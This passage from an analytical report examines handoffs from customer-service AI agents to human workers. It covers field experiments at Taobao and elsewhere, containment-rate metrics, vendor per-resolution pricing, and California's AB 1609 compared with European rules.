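The agent may well have left a few more problems unsolved than people did. Repeat contacts in its chats rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points, just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

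The agent improved ratings even for chats that people handled alone. Supervisors switched away from these chats less often because the agent did some of their work. The difference was only about six seconds per chat, and workers spent an average of 213 seconds of each chat looking at something else, so it may not explain the whole improvement.

People alone handled 94 percent of chats, so a small gain in those chats offset a large loss in the rest. But if both effects stayed the same size per chat, the average rating would start to fall once the agent took more than about 18 percent of chats.

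### Results for each route

To compare the routes, the researchers paired each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from the beginning, because chats were not assigned to routes at random. They matched the chats on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and how annoyed and how urgent the customer's first message sounded.

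| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Length as reported | Length converted | Repeat contacts | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical trigger | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional trigger | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.928 |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | Down 3.2 points (could be chance) | Down 0.524 |
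| No handoff | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | No clear change | Down 0.858 |

The table gives two figures for length because the paper measures changes on a logarithmic scale and presents them as percentages. This makes little difference for small changes but a lot for large ones. A logarithmic change of 0.408 multiplies the length of a chat by 1.5, so chats with an emotional trigger were about 50 percent longer. (The overall reduction of 16.8 percent converts to about 15.5 percent.)

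After a technical trigger, a person could fix the agent's failure, though the chat took longer. The person often couldn't do this when the trigger was emotional, and the customer spent 50% longer in the chat, was more likely to have to come back, and gave a rating almost one point lower.

Chats in which the worker stepped in had ratings between these two. The comparison with the emotional trigger is uncertain because only a few hundred chats of each kind had ratings, and the 0.4-point gap between them could be chance. The gap of about 9 points in repeat contacts is much less likely to be chance.

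### Most of the lost rating came from chats without a handoff

Customers whose chats never reached a person also gave much lower ratings, so bad handoffs can't be the only cause of the decline. Multiplying each route's share of chats by its change in rating gives a total loss of 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 in the randomised comparison. Chats without a handoff account for about two thirds of that total. Chats with an emotional trigger account for less than a fifth, so most of the loss would have remained even if Alibaba had made every emotional handoff as good as a chat with a person.

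Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the agent communicated. Their reason is that these customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. That is plausible, but some customers may not have come back because they gave up.

Matching also has a weakness here, because it only pairs chats that began alike. The emotional trigger applies to chats in which the customer became frustrated, while many of the chats paired with them presumably went smoothly. Some of the frustrated customers would have lost patience with a person too, so the drop of 0.928 probably overstates how much harm the agent and the handoff did. For chats without a handoff, the bias is in the opposite direction. Neither the programs nor the worker noticed anything wrong in those chats, so one would expect them to compare well with the average chat, which makes their low ratings more striking.

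### Did the workers give up?

Wang and colleagues argue that angry chats go badly partly because workers put less effort into them. They measured what each worker did after taking over, using the logs and a language model that scored the messages. The model's scores agreed with those of human raters in more than 90 percent of a sample.

| After the worker took over | Technical trigger | Emotional trigger | Worker stepped in |
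|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Worker's share of all exchanges in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Average time to reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Quality of the solution offered (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

Workers were as sympathetic to angry customers as to anyone else, but they offered fewer solutions and were less likely to take the initiative. The researchers compare this to learned helplessness, in which people give up after finding that effort makes no difference. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in the Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers try less because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

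Some of the figures in the table are weak evidence for this. The worker's share of the exchanges is low partly because the agent had already handled so many of them. The averages imply that customers had roughly seven exchanges with the agent before an emotional trigger and three before a technical one. The difference in reply times between those two routes is small enough to be due to chance.

The drop in initiative is more convincing, but it has other possible explanations. Workers had to follow the same procedures as the agent, so a worker who took over after seven exchanges may have had nothing to offer that the customer hadn't already rejected. Pay may also have reduced effort. For most chats, Taobao multiplied a worker's earnings by a quality bonus, but for chats the agent could take, the paper mentions only pay based on the number of chats. If nothing else counted, a worker who spent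 fifteen minutes winning back a furious customer would earn no more than one who closed the chat in five. The same pay rule applied to all three routes, but it would discourage effort most where winning back the customer takes longest.

### Would an earlier handoff help?

The emotional trigger tended to come late in a chat, when the customer's mood was already bad. Technical triggers and workers' own interventions came much earlier. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that early intervention is essential for maintaining the worker's effort.

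That guess is reasonable, but the experiment didn't vary when workers stepped in. Workers chose which chats to join and may have picked the ones they thought they could save. Alibaba could test the guess by making the frustration detector more sensitive for some randomly chosen workers than for others. A more sensitive detector would also bring workers into chats that the agent would have finished without trouble, so the test would have to count those interruptions as well as the customers helped.

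A company could instead have some workers only supervise the agent. They might notice frustration sooner, since they would have no chats of their own. But they would spend their days with customers the agent had just frustrated, and Lu asks "who wants that?" She suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for these workers. They might gradually lose touch with customers' problems, and the company would probably lose the improvement in other chats, which came from giving ordinary workers less to do.

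The agent dates from 2024, and a current model would probably fail less often. That would reduce the number of handoffs, but the remaining ones might not be easier, because the simplest failures are likely to disappear first.

### A fast reply after a failed bot

At Taobao the agent wrote to customers itself. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) examines an earlier experiment at a company that sells meals by subscription, covering more than 250,000 chats between December 2020 and November 2021. Customers might reach a worker after a chatbot had failed to help them, and that worker might be using an AI tool that suggested replies. The company gave workers the tool on different dates, and neither their experience nor their earlier speed predicted who got it first.

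The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, which covers 138 workers, reports that those with the tool replied 22 percent faster and wrote more empathetic messages. Their customers' mood also improved more during a chat.

When a chatbot had already failed to help and a worker with the tool replied very quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies improved their mood. This finding seems to rest on weaker evidence than the tool's overall effect, because the company varied who had the tool but not how long workers waited before replying.

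It does suggest that reply time is a poor measure of a handoff. Wang and colleagues interpret the slightly slower replies to angry customers at Taobao as a sign that workers had lost interest, but if Zhang and Narayandas are right, a short pause may be what such customers need. The content of the reply probably matters more than the delay.

The workers at the meal company were also about 1.8 percentage points less likely to copy the tool's suggestions word for word after a bot had failed to understand a customer. Zhang and Narayandas offer two explanations but couldn't tell which was right. Seeing the bot fail may have made workers trust the tool less, or they may have guessed that the customer was tired of automated replies.

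Customers with a repeated complaint gained little from the tool, even when the worker replied quickly and kindly. One customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries because of problems at a new fulfilment centre. The worker could explain the cause and offer credit but couldn't fix the centre, and the customer replied that this was "not a solution". Handing a customer to somebody with no more power than the bot provides more sympathy but doesn't solve the problem.

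### Telling customers that people are there

Some companies put a chatbot and its staff behind a single chat window, and employees answer whatever the chatbot can't. Customers may never learn that a person was involved. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) used a field experiment with real customers and a controlled online experiment to test what happens when a company tells customers about the human involvement.

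Customers who knew that staff were involved wrote more as they would to a person. The online experiment suggested that they did this because they were concerned about making a good impression. The chatbot could then handle fewer of their requests, so telling customers about the staff increased the staff's workload.

This result may be out of date. Chatbots built before the current language models could easily fail on a polite paragraph when they would have correctly processed the same request as three keywords. Current models can handle both, so the extra work should be smaller now, although the experiments can't confirm that. Customers might still ask for a person more often once they know one is available.

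Secrecy can also leave customers feeling fooled when they discover that a supposed person was a chatbot, according to research cited by Gnewuch and colleagues. Even a chatbot that only looks human can make an angry customer less satisfied. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) describes this effect in nearly 35,000 chats at a mobile phone company. The researchers attribute it to people expecting more help from a humanlike chatbot than it can give. If so, the person who takes over the chat also has a more disappointed customer to deal with.

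### Having to say it all again

Customers often complain that they have to explain everything twice when they are transferred, but there is little good evidence on how often this happens. Sobot's *AI Didn't Break Customer Support—Bad Handoffs Did* cites a Salesforce survey in which 66 percent of customers said they often have to repeat information to different representatives. Both companies sell customer-service software, and the question wasn't specifically about moving from a bot to a person. The figure is a reason to investigate the problem, but it doesn't show how often chatbot transfers cause it.

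A sample chat from the Taobao experiment shows that customers may repeat themselves even when the worker can see the earlier conversation. A customer had paid 653 for an order and got only 598 back. The agent apologised, then said the refund had gone through without a problem. The worker took over and asked the customer to confirm an order number. The customer did so and mentioned the 653 again. The worker then found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid it back. The repetition did little harm here, since it took one line and the customer ended the chat with thanks, but it could be much more tiresome in a longer dispute or with a worker who hadn't looked at the history.

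An earlier trial at Taobao comes closest to testing a remedy. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied a tool that gave workers a diagnosis of the customer's problem. As the Tuck School of Business describes it, the tool read the customer's orders and earlier conversations, then drafted a possible solution and a short summary, which the worker could send at the start of the chat. Customers had less routine explaining to do because they only had to check the summary, which takes less effort than writing one and shows them that somebody has looked at the case.

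That trial doesn't isolate repetition after a transfer, because the tool supplied a solution along with the summary. A direct test would be fairly easy with transcripts like Taobao's. Researchers could give the summary to a random half of workers taking over from an agent and count how many facts customers had to repeat.

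## Why is it hard to get from a bot to a person, and what does the law require?

A worker can take over a chat only if the customer gets past the bot first, and companies have a financial reason to make that difficult. A worker's time costs much more than a bot's, so a company usually saves money when a customer doesn't reach a worker.

### The flaw in the containment rate

The containment rate is the share of contacts that never reach a worker, so it rises even when customers give up. Suppose three bots each handle 1,000 chats, and every chat that goes to a worker costs the company $5.

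| Bot | Solved by the bot | Passed to staff | Customer gave up | Containment rate | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 300 | 100 | 70% | $1,500 |
| B | 350 | 300 | 350 | 70% | $1,500 |
| C | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% | $2,000 |

A and B have the same containment rate and cost, but B leaves 250 more customers without help. C is best for customers because it hands everyone it can't help to a person, but it has the lowest containment rate and the highest cost. A manager with a 70 percent containment target would have to reject C but could accept B.

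Companies have good reason to care about customers who give up, since they may also take their business elsewhere, but less so when those customers can't easily switch. A customer who abandons a refund claim also saves the company both the refund and the staff time. Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, argues that most large firms don't run customer service in order to serve customers, and that companies generally use AI for work they don't care about. That seems too sweeping, since a bot like A saves 600 people a wait, but a company that looks only at containment can't tell whether it has A or B.

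Companies also define success differently. Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, recommends reclassifying a contained session as unresolved if the customer contacts the company again about the same issue within 24 hours. That check misses unresolved problems when the customer waits two days or never comes back. Under Microsoft's definitions, a session that times out can count as resolved or abandoned, depending on whether the bot had reached its closing topic.

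Customer ratings are a poor guide to satisfaction because few people leave them. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) examined 70,000 support conversations, of which customers had rated only 5.55 percent. Tone is a poor guide too. Among rated conversations with a neutral tone, those the analysis classed as satisfied had an average rating of 4.3, while those classed as unsatisfied with an unresolved issue averaged 3.3.

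### Paying the vendor for each resolved chat

Many companies rent their bot from a vendor that charges for each conversation the bot resolves. The vendor earns nothing when a customer reaches a person, so it has its own reason to avoid handoffs. Two large vendors changed their rules in 2026.

PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. Zendesk's description of the pricing it introduced on May 18 confirms this and adds that if a customer doesn't follow up within 72 hours, Zendesk uses a language model to check from the conversation whether the bot met the request. Conversations that fail this check don't count against the company's allowance either. If the check were perfect, Zendesk would count 600 resolutions each for A and C and 350 for B. It can't be perfect, because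 a transcript in which the bot promises a refund doesn't show whether the money arrived.

Intercom charges $0.99 for each success by its agent, Fin. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that a success used to mean a conversation that Fin finished alone. Since March 12 it also includes a handoff planned by the business using Fin, such as when Fin collects the details of a disputed payment and passes them to a specialist. This removes Intercom's financial reason to discourage planned handoffs.

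Intercom still doesn't charge for unplanned handoffs, such as when a customer asks for a person or Fin escalates because the customer seems frustrated. But according to Fin's pricing page, if a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, that counts as an "assumed resolution" and the business using Fin pays $0.99. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. On the phone, Intercom counts a resolution if the call disconnects for any reason after the caller has received an answer.

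Under these rules, A and B would each earn the vendor $693 per 1,000 chats if nobody who gave up came back, while C would earn $594. The vendor would therefore lose $99 by handing over the 100 customers who give up under A. Intercom advises companies to set up rules that escalate frustrated customers, even though this is against its own short-term interest. Under either vendor's pricing, the company itself still pays $500 more in staff costs for C than for A.

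### Why people avoid starting with a bot

Customers have learned to expect little from bots. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) asked 400 people to recall a recent contact with a bot or a person. The ranges in the table come from two waves of the survey.

| | Chatbot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Waited less than a minute | 77–79% | 24–33% |
| Solved the problem | 34–42% | 79–87% |
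| Average satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 67 percent for Fin, far above the 34 to 42 percent in the survey. Fin may well be better than the bots the respondents remembered, but Intercom also counts customers who left without saying anything as resolved.

Kagan and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off between a fast, unreliable bot and a slow, reliable person. A customer who goes straight to a person spends the wait plus the conversation. A customer who tries the bot first spends the bot's time, and if the bot fails, the wait and the conversation as well. If the wait for a person is the same in both cases, the bot saves time on average when

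bot's time < p × (wait + conversation with a person)

where p is the bot's chance of success. If each of the three stages takes 20 seconds, going straight to a person takes 40 seconds. Starting with a bot that succeeds half the time also takes 40 seconds on average, and a bot that succeeds 75 percent of the time cuts this to 30.

The researchers offered people a series of such choices and then made them sit through three of the options they had picked. Participants were paid a fixed amount, so picking a slower option only took up more of their own time. In each set of 11 choices, someone who cared only about speed would pick the bot 5.5 times on average, counting a tie as half.

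In one version, the options had no labels and involved no chance. One had a single service stage and the other had two. People chose the two-stage option only about 4.4 times in 11, so they were willing to lose time just to avoid a transfer. They chose it even less often when the second stage depended on chance, as it does with a real bot. Kagan and colleagues call this combined reluctance "gatekeeper aversion".

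Labelling the options "chatbot" and "live agent" made a clear difference only when the waits were longer. When a bot and a person performed identically, people split almost evenly between them in two tests. People therefore seem to mind the risk of having to start again with someone else more than they mind talking to a machine.

Three changes could make customers more willing to try a bot:

- **Showing the average total time for each option.** With longer waits, this raised the share choosing the bot by up to 20 percentage points. With short waits it had no clear effect.
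- **A bot that admits when it can't help.** Compared with a bot that always suggested a solution, right or wrong, an honest one attracted roughly 5 to 10 points more people when waits were short and the bot was the quicker choice. With longer waits there was no clear difference.
- **A shorter queue after the bot fails.** The researchers estimated this effect with a model based on people's choices. Making the wait for these customers 10 percent shorter than for those who went straight to the queue cut staffing costs by up to 14.7 percent.

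In the experiments, waits lasted seconds, participants knew the bot's exact chance of success, and the human agent never failed. Real customers know much less, and the most important unknown may be how long they will have to spend with the bot. Suppose a human agent would take 15 minutes, including the queue, and the bot succeeds 38 percent of the time. Trying the bot for three minutes is worthwhile, because it saves an average of 5.7 minutes (38 percent of 15) with the human agent. If customers had to spend ten minutes with the bot before they could leave, it would need to succeed at least two thirds of the time. A company that makes its bot hard to leave therefore gives customers a good reason not to try it.

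### What California's law requires

California's AB 1609 requires large companies to give customers an easy way to reach a person. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reprints, applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally that provide goods and services to Californians. It applies whether or not they use a chatbot, so it also covers ordinary phone queues.

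| Stage | The company's duty |
|---|---|
| While the customer talks to a bot | Never present the bot as human. Disclose clearly that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled |
| When the customer wants a person | Offer a simple way to ask for one, in every channel where the company provides customer service, at least during business hours |
| After the request | Make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to give them a specific appointment within one business day |
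| After the connection | Make a good-faith effort to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and all waits together to an hour |

The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemails, and a company without a phone line doesn't have to open one. The law exempts services with a free version, hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, and phone and water services that comply with certain existing rules. It also excuses failures caused by emergencies, power shutoffs and IT outages.

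Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer stuck with a bot can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A company meets the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance, so one customer's 40-minute wait doesn't prove a violation.

If every blocked customer counted as a violation and saved the company $5, penalties of $10,000 each would exceed the savings once prosecutors penalised more than one case in 2,000. But the text doesn't specify whether violations are counted by customer, and proving even one case in 2,000 could be hard.

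### From five minutes to fifteen

The bill was much stricter when Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's office (2026) announced it in January. It required companies to provide a live representative within five minutes of a request, by chat or phone. *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes the April version, which instead required a good-faith effort to do so within 15 minutes.

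That version also required companies to tell customers how long they would wait and let them choose between text, email and phone, but neither duty is in the final law. Losing the wait estimate is a pity, because information about time strongly affected people's choices in the experiments by Kagan and colleagues. But legislators also dropped a broad exception, which many companies could have claimed, for situations where time pressure on staff might lead to fraud.

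A union, the Communications Workers of America District 9, sponsored the bill. It argued that bots trap customers in loops of scripted answers, with serious consequences for people who need help with their health or employment, and that the technology threatens workers' jobs. The Assembly committee cites an Ipsos paper in which 35 percent of respondents said chatbots solve their problems effectively and 85 percent said they usually need a person. The union has an interest in requiring companies to employ people, but the survey by Kagan and colleagues suggests that its complaint about bots was justified.

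Business groups objected mainly to the bill's time limits. CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that fixed limits would push staff to work fast rather than carefully and make it harder to put urgent cases first. It added that companies might have to employ enough people for their busiest hour all day. InternetWorks, an industry group quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), said that phone calls can be less secure than online tools for customers who need to prove their identity. It also warned that companies might drop helpful AI tools to avoid the bill's requirements, but this objection no longer applies because a company that drops its bot must still provide a person.

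The final law meets several of the coalition's demands. It lists outages and power shutoffs as valid excuses and allows appointments, so a company can spread a surge of requests over the next day. It leaves out the coalition's proposal to apply the duty only after a bot has failed, so customers can ask for a person straight away.

The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected that the five-minute version didn't require companies to record their response times, so the state would have to prove repeated violations from customers' complaints alone. The objection also applies to the final law, which sets a longer limit but still doesn't require these records.

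### Rights to a person in Europe and in Congress

European law gives people several rights, most of them narrower than California's. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can generally refuse to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the rejection of a loan. If a contract or their consent permits such a decision, they can still give their side, contest the result and have a person intervene. These rights don't help a customer when a company's bot can't find their parcel. Even when the rights apply, the company normally has a month to respond.

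Within its scope, though, Article 22 demands more than AB 1609. It gives people a right to contest a decision, which means little unless somebody reconsiders the decision. But a company can comply with AB 1609 by connecting the customer to a worker who has no power to change anything.

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to be reachable. In a 2019 case about Amazon, the EU Court of Justice held that this doesn't always mean by phone. A web form, a chat or a call-back service can be enough if it allows direct and efficient communication. The case was about phone numbers, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot alone would be enough, though a bot that repeats the same wrong answer is hard to call efficient.

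Since June 2026, a newer EU directive has applied to financial services sold at a distance. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots, consumers can ask for a person before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

Spain's customer service law of December 2025 comes closest to California's. It covers large companies and basic services such as electricity and water, bars them from relying on automated answering alone, and sets a target of answering 95 percent of calls within three minutes. A percentage target is easier to audit than a requirement of good faith, but it permits some long waits, which could all fall on the days when customers most need help.

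Two US senators proposed a bill in 2025 that would require customer-service agents to disclose their location and whether they are AI. Customers could then ask for a transfer to a call centre in the United States, according to the California Senate committee. The committee noted in June 2026 that federal efforts had not yet succeeded.

### Does a time limit make a handoff good?

AB 1609 regulates how soon a customer must reach a person, but not what that person must know or be able to do. CalChamber asked whether the wait should count as over when the customer reaches any live representative or only one who can deal with the problem. The enacted text defines a customer service agent as a person who provides customer service or support, so almost anyone on the staff seems to qualify. The one-hour limit on total waiting gives customers some protection against being repeatedly transferred.

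The law also doesn't require the bot to pass on the conversation. A company could comply by connecting every customer in 14 minutes to a worker who asks for the order number again, or by connecting nobody within 15 minutes and offering everyone an appointment for the next day. An appointment might be better for a complicated billing dispute if the worker used the time to read the history, but it would be far too late for a customer whose bank card has just been stolen. The law has no faster track for urgent cases. Pharmacies are a partial exception, since they can comply by returning a call within one business hour.

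At Taobao, frustrated customers tended to reach a worker late. Californians in that position can now leave the bot earlier, but they have to know to ask for a person, because the legal time limit starts only when they ask.

Fifteen minutes is also longer than most people say they would wait. The Senate committee quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 percent preferred to wait at least a minute for a person over getting an AI assistant at once. Only about 13 percent of the whole sample said they would wait 11 minutes or more. Someone who hangs up after ten minutes hasn't waited longer than the law allows, so a company could lose many customers from its queue and still appear to comply. The containment rate has the same flaw, because it can count customers who give up as successes.

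Time limits may make staff hurry, but this isn't inevitable. The law limits waiting time, not the length of the conversation. An understaffed company can meet the limit by rushing its customers, but it can also hire more staff or book appointments.

The Reason Foundation proposed judging companies by whether they resolve customers' problems, with either a person or a machine. That is closer to what customers want, but it depends on measuring resolution honestly. If companies could use their own figures, a customer who left in frustration might count as a success, as under Fin's billing rules. Regulators could instead require companies to record how long each customer waited, how many left before reaching anyone, and how many returned with the same problem within a week. They would also have to telephone a sample of the customers who never came back, because logs don't record whether those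 people got what they needed.
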